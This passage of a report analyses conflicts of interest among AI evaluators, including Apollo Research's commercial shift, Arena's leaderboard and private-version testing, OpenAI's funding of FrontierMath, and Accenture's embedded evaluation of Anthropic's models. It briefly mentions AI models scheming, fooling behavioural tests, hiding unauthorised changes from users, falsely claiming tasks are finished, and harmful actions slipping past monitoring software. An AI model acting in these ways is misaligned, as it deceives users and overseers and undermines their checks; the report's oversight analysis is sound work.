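Grants had helped pay for Apollo's tests and software, so the new company could not take them without paying. American charities must use their assets for charitable purposes and may not sell them to insiders for less than they are worth. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at the appraised price.

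This is a good safeguard against an obvious abuse, although outsiders can't check how well it worked. Apollo's announcement omits the price, the name of the firm, and who approved the sale for the nonprofit. The price matters because tests for scheming aren't traded on an open market, so a valuer has to estimate their future income. If a set of tests would earn $1 million a year for five years, it would be worth about $3 million today at a discount rate of 20% and about $2 million at 40%. Either rate could be reasonable for a risky young business.

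A valuation of intellectual property may also leave out things that grants helped build, such as Apollo's working relationships with developers. Luthien had less to transfer because its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the company when they incorporated it.

The nonprofit's remaining money creates another conflict of interest. The precise plans were not settled in January 2026, but Apollo wrote that the nonprofit might spend it on building the field of evaluations, on the science of scheming or on the governance of AI that escapes human control. All of these fit its charitable mission, but some of the results could also help Apollo sell products. It would be safest for people without shares in the company to approve the grants, and publishing the results would let competitors use them too.

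### New shareholders

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round (a start-up's first substantial sale of shares). The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and individuals such as the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company it sold. It described the investors as people who understand and support its mission, and said they had offered more money than it wanted. A company in that position can choose among investors and refuse bad terms, but it may have less choice in a later round if sales disappoint.

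In a November 2025 policy, two months before it announced the conversion, Apollo Research ruled out investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. That would stop OpenAI from buying shares in Apollo, for instance. The policy does not mention investors who own shares in those organisations. A venture fund with a small holding in Apollo and a large one in a developer could lose far more from a damaging report about the developer than it would gain from Apollo's success. Apollo could address this by asking investors to disclose their holdings in developers and by keeping investors with large holdings out of decisions about reports.

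Founders can also keep control through shares with extra votes. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares have one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors only while the founders remain committed to it. Both have signed pledges to remain so. Luthien's charter also allows a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" to elect a director, but the company has put off the appointment without setting a deadline.

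### Selling protection against the risks it studies

Apollo Research is building Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents, while also studying scheming and evaluating models inside the companies that develop them. A separate team makes the product. Apollo plans to sell it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and then to a broader market. The intended customers therefore include AI developers, although Apollo's announcement does not name any customers.

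Suppose Apollo finds that coding agents often hide unauthorised changes from their users. Companies that use those agents would have more reason to buy a monitor, so Apollo would have a financial interest in alarming findings about AI agents generally. It would also have an interest in reporting mildly on a particular client's model, to keep that client. These pressures do not cancel out, because a report can be alarming about the technology while still being gentle about the client.

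Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 and, according to Apollo Research, explained why tools for detecting misaligned AI are becoming less effective. Apollo could profit if companies respond by spending more on detection. But at its launch in 2023, when it had no product to sell, Apollo already expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test of their behaviour. Its interest in scheming came before its product, Watcher, so Watcher can't explain why Apollo began to study scheming. Watcher could still influence how Apollo words later results or which related risks it leaves out.

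Apollo's November 2025 policy also bars payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated from that evaluation. Both rules are useful, but neither covers an employee who owns shares in Apollo itself. Such an employee might gain from a finding that helps sell Watcher, even if she owns nothing in the developer she is testing. If all staff own shares, Apollo can't solve this by replacing her with a colleague. It could ask an outside reviewer to check findings that bear directly on Watcher.

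Evaluating a developer's own monitoring system would be harder still, since Apollo may be selling a competing one. Apollo's product team could also learn something useful from access to that system. Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, which would help keep a developer's secrets from the product team. The separation would be more convincing if Apollo also disclosed whether product managers can see findings early, whether researchers' pay depends on product sales, and which of the developers it evaluates have bought Watcher.

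### One mission director on a board of three

Apollo protects its mission mainly by reserving the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate that lets them put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was the first appointee.

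Kokotajlo has put his independence ahead of money before. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares there. OpenAI later dropped the threat to former employees' shares. Apollo's announcement does not mention whether he still owns any. This would be worth disclosing because Apollo evaluates OpenAI.

The mission director has one of the board's three votes. If the board decides by majority, he can't block a product launch or a contract when the other two directors agree. His vote would decide the matter if they disagreed, for example if a founder wanted to publish a report and an investor did not. On a board of five, he would have one vote in five. A sixth seat would go to a second mission director, and the two would together hold a third of the votes, which is not enough to pass or block anything on their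 own.

The special mandate gives a mission director more freedom in how he votes, but no additional votes. Its value depends on powers that Apollo did not describe in January:

- whether he can veto a sale of the company, a change to its purpose or the removal of the mission seats
- who can appoint and dismiss him, since shareholders who could replace him at will could also replace a director who refused their favourite deal
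- whether he can see unpublished findings and speak to researchers without managers present
- whether he can publish his objections, or must keep the board's discussions confidential

Without these powers, his strongest way to object would be to resign publicly, as most of Axon's ethics board did.

Apollo wrote that it was working on further governance measures. In July 2026, its team page listed Kokotajlo as the only board member and three other people as advisers. Hobbhahn may well hold another seat, but the page gives only his executive role, so readers can't tell who could outvote the mission director. Apollo's posts through October 2026 include several about evaluating models from inside developers, but none presented as an account of its own governance. Its one general update, from May, announced a San Francisco office and hiring. Apollo may have adopted further protections privately,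 but outsiders can't rely on them.

### Arena's change from research project to company

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, went through a larger and faster change. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores and ranks the models. The main ranking measures what people prefer, so a dangerous model can still score well.

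The Arena project ran on grants and donations. Its backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Google's data science platform, Kaggle, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. Arena was therefore already receiving money from Google, whose models it ranked.

Arena incorporated in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it had "outgrown an academic project" (PYMNTS, *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*, 2025). In September, Arena launched AI Evaluations, which sells developers and other companies detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. The company reported annualised revenue of more than $30 million by December and raised another $150 million in January, at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026).

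Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). That valuation is 31 times its June revenue. If investors later valued Arena at only 10 times its revenue, it would need revenue of $310 million a year to be worth the same, so they must expect its sales to grow a great deal.

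### Complaints that predate Arena's income

The best-known criticism of Arena appeared in April 2025, before Arena had sold anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

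Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because each score contains some luck. In symbols, if a developer tests N versions:

E[highest of the N scores] > E[score of any one version]

This holds even when the versions are identical. When the researchers secretly entered the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two scores. A model with a 17-point lead would beat its rival only about 52% of the time, so small errors can change a ranking.

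Arena correctly objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, about 21 points either way. But a developer who picks the highest of several scores exploits luck within that margin. If 27 identical models were scored with errors of that size, the best score would on average be about 21 points too high. More votes would shrink the error. Arena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

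Arena had a stronger case against the paper's largest figure, a simulated gain of about 100 points. That gain depended on an assumption about how much the versions would vary. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The paper also found that Arena showed some developers' models to users much more often. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller developer. More appearances give a developer more examples of what Arena's users ask and prefer. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in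 the public ranking.

The two sides also disputed how much attention open models received. Arena put their share at 40.9% and attributed a figure of 8.8% to the paper. But the published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. The researchers had their own conflict of interest, which they disclosed in the paper. Many of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

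Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by Arena's first response on social media. He wrote that it failed to address developers' ability to test dozens of versions and hide all but the best. Arena has since improved some of its rules, as its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, shows.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
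|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers can withdraw private versions, and Arena shares their results privately |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models mainly to reduce uncertainty about their scores | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
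| List every retired model | Adopted |

If Arena tested a model privately, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In 2025, it promised this only when a developer tested more than 10 models at once. The change removes much of the luck from the highest score. It does not show how many versions failed, or whether the developer chose the one that best suited Arena's voters.

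None of these complaints shows that selling evaluations corrupted the ranking, because Arena did not yet sell them. Arena also publicly criticised Meta that April, saying the company should have made it clearer that it had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and tightened its rules.

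### Complaints about Arena's income

The later complaint is that Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks, as in the TechCrunch headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and they can use its results to improve their models. Arena does not publish how much each one pays.

Arena's revenue rises with the number of contests, votes and prompts each customer runs, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. This gives Arena a new financial interest in an old dispute over whether to limit how many unreleased versions a developer can test. If developers pay for those tests, limiting each developer to three versions at a time would now reduce Arena's revenue. In early 2025, the same limit would have risked little beyond developers' goodwill. Payment by use also lets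 an angry customer cut its spending without waiting for an annual contract to end.

Competition among customers may protect the ranking better than Arena's promise to stay neutral. If Arena unfairly raised an OpenAI model's rank, Google and xAI would fall behind it, and they have the money and expertise to investigate. A private assessment for a single developer lacks this check. But the large customers could all benefit from rules that favour companies with many models to test. Smaller developers and university groups, which buy less, would be at a disadvantage.

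Arena's investors have similar opposing interests. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Each would gain if the developer it backed did well in Arena's ranking, so they would probably disagree about which one to favour. But both would lose if Arena's findings damaged confidence in AI companies generally.

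That second possibility matters more now that Arena has begun to rank models on alignment. The ranking covers actions that users did not authorise, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models led, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. There is no evidence that payment affected this order, and one developer's good result would by itself be weak evidence of favouritism.

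Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can repeat some of its calculations and find errors in published scores. They can't use this material to discover an unfavourable private test that a developer withdrew. Volunteers also have an interest in those tests, because their votes and questions help developers improve their models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it shares conversations with developers after removing details that could identify users. Arena could give the public more in return for this unpaid work by publishing the number of private versions behind each released model, without revealing a secret model's name.

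### Developers that own part of an evaluator

A developer can also buy shares in an evaluator. Scale AI sells data for training models and publishes rankings of them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses Scale as an example of a private evaluator, one that hides some or all of its testing process. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions, but it also prevents readers from repeating the test.

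In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's shares carried no votes, so they gave it no power to order a change in Scale's model rankings. Scale still had a reason to please Meta, an owner and large customer whose models it ranked. Scale could reduce the conflict by disclosing Meta's stake beside every ranking and letting an outside group rerun the secret tests on Meta's models and their closest rivals.

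Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of the outside organisations that assess OpenAI. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. A critical report about OpenAI could help Anthropic, so its stake might push Goodfire towards harshness rather than leniency. OpenAI also has reason to worry that its secrets could reach Anthropic through Goodfire. A small stake gives Anthropic little control, particularly if it has no board seat and no right to see information about clients. Goodfire could reassure both OpenAI and readers by publishing the size of the stake and the rights that come with it.

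## What changes when the developer pays for the test?

A developer can gain influence over an evaluator by paying for a test, even if it owns no part of the evaluator. When OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark in 2024, it also got the questions, most of the answers and a say in when the public learned of its role. When Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate its models in 2026, the two companies already ran a business together. In both cases, these other arrangements created a more serious conflict of interest than the payment did.

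### How OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure how well AI models reason. It tests ability rather than safety, but a developer could commission a test of dangerous capabilities on the same terms. The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders for the full benchmark before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

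OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

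More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and agreed to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a contractor's complaint reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but many did not know.

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its new model, o3, on 20 December. That day, it reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

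The contractor complained publicly in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus had accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make o3 look closer to human-level AI than it was.

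### Payment, ownership, access and secrecy

Critics often treated the arrangement as a single scandal, but it involved four problems that could each have caused a different kind of harm.

Payment gave Epoch a reason to please OpenAI, which later commissioned a set of even harder problems. A sponsor could use that influence to get an easier test or one that suits its models. There is no sign that OpenAI got an easier test, since its GPT-4 scored below 2%. A very hard test could still suit a company about to announce a much better model, but it would be equally useful to anyone measuring progress.

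Because OpenAI owned the problems, it controlled who else could use them. Other evaluators would have needed its permission to repeat Epoch's tests, as would rival developers to practise on the same questions. This gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, whether or not it used that advantage. The contract did not let OpenAI block Epoch's scores, an important protection that ownership could easily have removed.

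Access to the answers created the most obvious risk to the score. A model trained on the solutions can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the material for training. Such a promise is hard to enforce and, as he described it, did not rule out other uses. For example, OpenAI could have tested many unfinished models on the problems and kept the training methods that worked best. The resulting model might really be better at mathematics, but competitors would not have had the same chance to improve.

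There is no public proof that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. OpenAI had not answered a question about this when Meyer wrote on 21 January. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's result does not prove cheating either because, as Epoch pointed out, OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

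The evidence of harm is clearest for secrecy. Epoch AI acknowledged that many contributors did not know about the industry sponsorship, so they could not consider it when deciding whether to help. Some might have refused to write problems that a developer could use to improve its models. For several weeks after the launch, readers could not know that a developer had paid for the benchmark. When they learned of OpenAI's support in December, they still did not know that OpenAI had access to the answers.

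Secrecy also made the other three problems worse. Readers who know that the sponsor has the answers can treat the sponsor's score with caution until someone else confirms it. The same payment and ownership terms would have done less damage if Epoch had published them in November.

### How much can a holdout set check?

A holdout set is a group of test questions that the evaluator withholds from the developer, so a model cannot score well on them by having seen the answers. If a model does much better on the other questions than on the holdout, it may have benefited from earlier exposure to them. Epoch planned to use its 50 problems this way.

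The 50-problem holdout was not ready when OpenAI announced o3. In January, Besiroglu said OpenAI had not seen it, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. In its fuller account, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI would receive the holdout questions but not the solutions. A developer with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, so the holdout made misuse more expensive but not impossible.

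Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 25% on both groups and has never seen any of the answers. Chance alone could easily produce a noticeable gap between its scores:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 13 percentage points

A drop from 25% on the 250 other problems to 15% on the holdout could therefore be bad luck. A drop to 5% would be much harder to explain by luck. Even then, the holdout problems might be more difficult, especially if Epoch wrote or chose them later.

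Epoch could check for this by testing a rival's model that had seen neither group of problems. If the rival's score fell by eight points on the holdout and OpenAI's fell by ten, exposure would explain little of OpenAI's drop. The comparison works only if the rival's model can solve enough problems to show a difference. At the 2% success rate of earlier models, it would have solved about five of the 250 problems and one of the 50, which is far too few.

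A holdout can help limit the sponsor's access to answers, but it has almost no effect on the other three problems. The sponsor still pays, owns the questions and can keep its role secret if the contract allows. It can also use the 250 questions outside the holdout to guide its research.

Hiding the questions as well as the answers from the developer is difficult because an evaluator normally tests a model by sending the questions to the developer's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a more secure method that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used to test Google's Gemini. The parties first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, then entered a protected area of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade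 the answers. The method kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

This gives better protection than Epoch's holdout, since a developer can't solve questions it has never seen. But AVERI gave its report to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

### Did Epoch change its rules?

Epoch AI promised that future contributors could learn about industry funding and access to the data before they took part. It also promised to disclose sponsorship and access agreements publicly without being asked, and to contact existing contributors individually.

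Epoch's public funding page is good evidence that Epoch has become more open. The page names OpenAI as a partner. Epoch's rules on editorial independence and publication address the kind of contract that caused the trouble in 2024, although Epoch allows exceptions.

The page is weaker evidence about the promise to contributors. Before a mathematician writes a problem, she needs to know who will own it and who will see her solution, and she can't learn that from a general list of past partners. The best evidence would be what Epoch tells contributors on each new project, or accounts from the contributors.

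### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, which wanted a benchmark from Epoch, Anthropic wanted a team to work inside the company. Accenture's Faculty leads that work as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Its tasks include attacking models to expose faults (red-teaming), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but the announcements do not give a price. The companies said they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The $1 billion is not a fee or a firm commitment, and some of it might pay for Anthropic's own staff.

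The companies' commercial partnership is older. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies use Claude. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of its programmers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Szkutak (2025) reported in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* that the deal lasts three years and that the companies did not disclose its financial terms.

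The partnership also sells products that depend on Claude being safe. On its sales page for the partnership, Accenture promises that clients can introduce AI "with less risk" and promotes Cyber.AI, a security platform the two companies launched together. If Faculty found that Claude sometimes broke into systems it was supposed to protect, Accenture's sales staff would have to answer customers' questions about the finding.

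### Why the joint business may matter more than the fee

An evaluator loses its fee only if the developer reacts badly to a report. Accenture could lose consulting income even if Anthropic welcomed criticism, because an alarming finding might persuade clients to delay a Claude project or choose another model. A contract that prevented Anthropic from cancelling the evaluation would protect the fee but not the consulting income.

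The fee is also small relative to Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion, the average of $200 million a year would be less than 0.3% of that revenue. Losing such a client would barely affect Accenture, though it would put many small evaluators out of business.

The income from Claude projects is not public, but by a rough calculation it could be larger. Accenture has about 799,000 employees and earns around $88,000 per employee. At that rate, the 30,000 staff trained on Claude would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. If only a tenth of their work depended on Claude, that work would bring in about $260 million.

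Suppose Anthropic pays Faculty $50 million a year and there is a 10% chance that a harsh report would cost Faculty two years of fees. The expected loss is $50 million × 10% × 2 = $10 million. If the same report reduced Accenture's Claude work by 5% for two years, Accenture would lose another $260 million × 5% × 2 = $26 million. Both percentages are guesses, but a small fall in consulting sales can cost more than a real risk of losing the evaluation contract.

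Tech Policy Press cites Enron, a common example, as a case in which financial ties undermined oversight. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged Enron's accounts. This does not prove that the consulting income caused Andersen's failures, since auditors also depend on fees from clients that buy only audits.

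Several facts reduce the conflict for Accenture. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If half of the clients who abandoned Claude hired Accenture to install an OpenAI model instead, the $26 million loss in the example would shrink to $13 million. Accenture also advises about 9,000 clients, who might leave if they discovered it had hidden a dangerous fault in a product it recommended. Its own programmers use Claude Code, which gives it another reason to want accurate results.

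The three-year commercial deal should end around December 2028, but the planned investment in evaluation runs until 2031. Accenture will therefore probably have to negotiate a new commercial deal while Faculty is still evaluating Anthropic's models. Even if neither side mentioned the evaluations, everyone would understand that a hostile report could affect the mood of those talks.

### What the open letter would forbid

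On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: developers should not own or govern evaluators, and evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with developers or accept payment that depends on the evaluation's findings.

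The letter's conditions allow developers to pay for the test. A flat fee would meet them if Faculty received it whatever it concluded. But the joint business appears to break the rule on other commercial work, as Tom's Guide also pointed out. Accenture could argue that the business is too small to be significant, because Claude projects are probably a minor part of its $70 billion in revenue. However, a dedicated business group with 30,000 trained staff seems significant in the ordinary sense, and the people who run it may care much more about its sales than Accenture's shareholders do.

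Anthropic's own definition of independence bans financial dependence on the developer, a condition Accenture can meet more easily than a small evaluator because it has so many other clients. The definition can miss the conflict that the letter addresses, in which an evaluator does not need the developer's money to survive but still earns a lot by selling the developer's products.

Some of the letter's signatories may benefit from a strict rule. Tom's Guide describes the letter as the work of a group of evaluators, and a ban on other commercial business would exclude many of the large consulting firms that might compete with them. The rule still makes sense, because readers can check whether two companies have a business partnership more easily than measure its effect on a report.

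### Anthropic's reasons for paying Accenture

Anthropic considers the work too important and urgent to wait for an ideal funding source. In the long term, it prefers pooled or government funding, which it had proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such a system exists, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators.

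This is a reasonable argument for paying somebody, but not for paying a firm that also sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic's explanation is that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice. A tester with that experience might notice that employees routinely approve an agent's actions without reading them, which a laboratory test could miss. Accenture's consulting work therefore provides some of the expertise Anthropic wants, but it also creates the conflict of interest.

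Faculty had its own experience before this partnership. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for several leading AI developers and helped build the early warning system that Britain's health service used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says being part of Accenture lets it work on a much larger scale. Anthropic could in principle have hired a similar specialist not owned by a company that sells Claude, although such a firm might have taken longer to expand.

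The deal is not exclusive. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A mild report from Faculty would be embarrassing if METR examined the same safeguards and found a serious fault. This check would be much weaker if Anthropic assigned each evaluator a different subject, because their reports could not contradict each other.

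### Evaluators that use their own money

Anthropic was already discussing embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funding when it announced the Accenture deal. Six METR researchers have since received employee-level access. METR has no consulting business that sells Claude and receives no fee from Anthropic, so it avoids both of Accenture's financial conflicts of interest.

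METR refuses money from AI companies, which answers the concern about direct payment but not every concern about its independence. According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned that independence because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on Anthropic for access as much as a paid evaluator would.

A nonprofit can afford a small embedded team. Six researchers at METR's highest advertised salary of $503,000 would cost about $3 million a year. A team of 20 at each of five developers would cost about $50 million a year in salaries alone, and the $71 million recently committed to METR would cover that for about 17 months. That money must also fund METR's other research, so donations would probably have to grow a lot to support large teams at every major developer.

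### What developers' money can buy

Developers can fund evaluation work that grants do not always cover. Epoch approached other funders before it accepted OpenAI's offer to fund FrontierMath, a benchmark that took dozens of expert mathematicians to build. Without that offer, the benchmark might have been smaller or appeared much later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs a viable business model. Regular fees would let a firm hire permanent staff for work that a foundation might fund for only a year or two.

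Developer funding can also save time, since a developer can approve a contract within days, while a foundation may take months to consider a proposal. Speed matters when a model is about to be released, but it leaves little time to resolve conflicts. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days after promising to embed evaluators, while it was still working out many details of how embedded evaluation would operate.

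Payment is hardest to justify as a way to get access, since METR works inside Anthropic without a fee. A paid contract may still help if it gives the evaluator a legal right to certain records or a minimum amount of time with a model. An unpaid evaluator could negotiate the same terms, but a developer might take them more seriously in a contract with a large firm that has its own lawyers. Neither arrangement guarantees that the evaluator controls its report. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluator firms that are new to it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

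Access to employees is only useful if they feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, CNBC reported, and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. If employees are afraid to speak, paying those assessors more would not make employees more candid in interviews.

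Developer payment is easiest to defend for work that others can repeat. For example, a developer might pay for a large set of hacking exercises while the evaluator keeps ownership of them, publishes the terms and lets a second group rerun a sample. That group could then detect a softened score fairly easily. Money the developer does not control, such as grants, is most valuable for judging a company's internal safeguards, because outsiders can rarely repeat that work. Anthropic, however, is now paying Accenture to do this kind of work.

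## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

METR takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could still remove passages from METR and Redwood Research's report on the attack on Hugging Face, because it had let the researchers see its records on terms that protected its confidential information. Evaluators accept such terms whoever pays for their work, and the terms determine how much of what they learn reaches the public.

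### From corrections to a veto

The least restrictive term lets the developer point out errors in a draft, while the evaluator decides what to change. This is useful because outsiders can easily misread a company's internal records. But a developer's comments can also alter a report without correcting any facts. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost.

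Redaction gives the developer more power because it lets the developer delete true statements. The extent of that power depends on what the contract treats as confidential. If the contract names a few narrow categories, such as customers' data, the developer will struggle to justify cutting an embarrassing paragraph about its safety tests. If the contract covers everything the evaluator learned on site, the developer can justify cutting almost any paragraph.

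An evaluator can limit the damage from a developer's deletions by keeping the right to tell readers about them. Otherwise, readers can't tell a report with ten deletions from a complete one. It is better if the evaluator may also say whether each deletion was justified. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. There were five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR wrote that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

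Some contracts require attestation, a formal statement from the developer that a fact is true. Readers can put more weight on an attested fact than on something an employee said in a meeting. However, if the evaluator may not publish a fact without an attestation, the developer can block publication by not providing one.

Delay can make an accurate report useless. Suppose an evaluator finishes its report on 1 March, the developer plans to release the model on 15 March, and the contract gives the developer 30 days to review the report. The report may not appear until 31 March, 16 days after the release. If the contract sets no deadline, the developer can hold the report indefinitely without ever refusing permission to publish it.

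The strongest term requires the developer's approval of the full text, which gives the developer a veto. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the company's contracts with outside testers, and one extract contains such a veto. A tester may use its work for research or academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The ban on commercial use would also stop an evaluator from turning a pre-release finding into a product, which removes one conflict of interest.

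The definition of confidential information in the same extract includes everything a tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased OpenAI model, and it treats each version of a model separately. Testers often see an early version that is never released, so their findings about it could stay confidential after the launch, even if the released model has the same fault. Another extract makes the terms of the contract confidential too, so a tester might be unable to tell readers what it had agreed to. Under a third, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model may no longer be in use.

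OpenAI described its reviews as checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. It also wrote that it offers all its assessors compensation, in money or credits, and never ties payment to results. Those reports show that OpenAI allows outside work to be published, but not whether it has refused any other reports, since a tester under this contract would need permission to publish a refused report.

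### How a report can keep a finding and lose the evidence

A developer can usually weaken a conclusion in an evaluator's report without deleting the conclusion itself. Suppose an evaluator makes 200 attempts to get a harmful action past a developer's monitoring software, and 30 succeed. The developer leaves the sentence "the monitor missed some harmful actions" in the report but redacts the numbers and the method. The finding is still true and unfavourable, but readers can't tell whether the monitor missed 1 attempt in 200 or 30 in 200, or whether the attempts were crude or ingenious, so they can't judge how worried to be.

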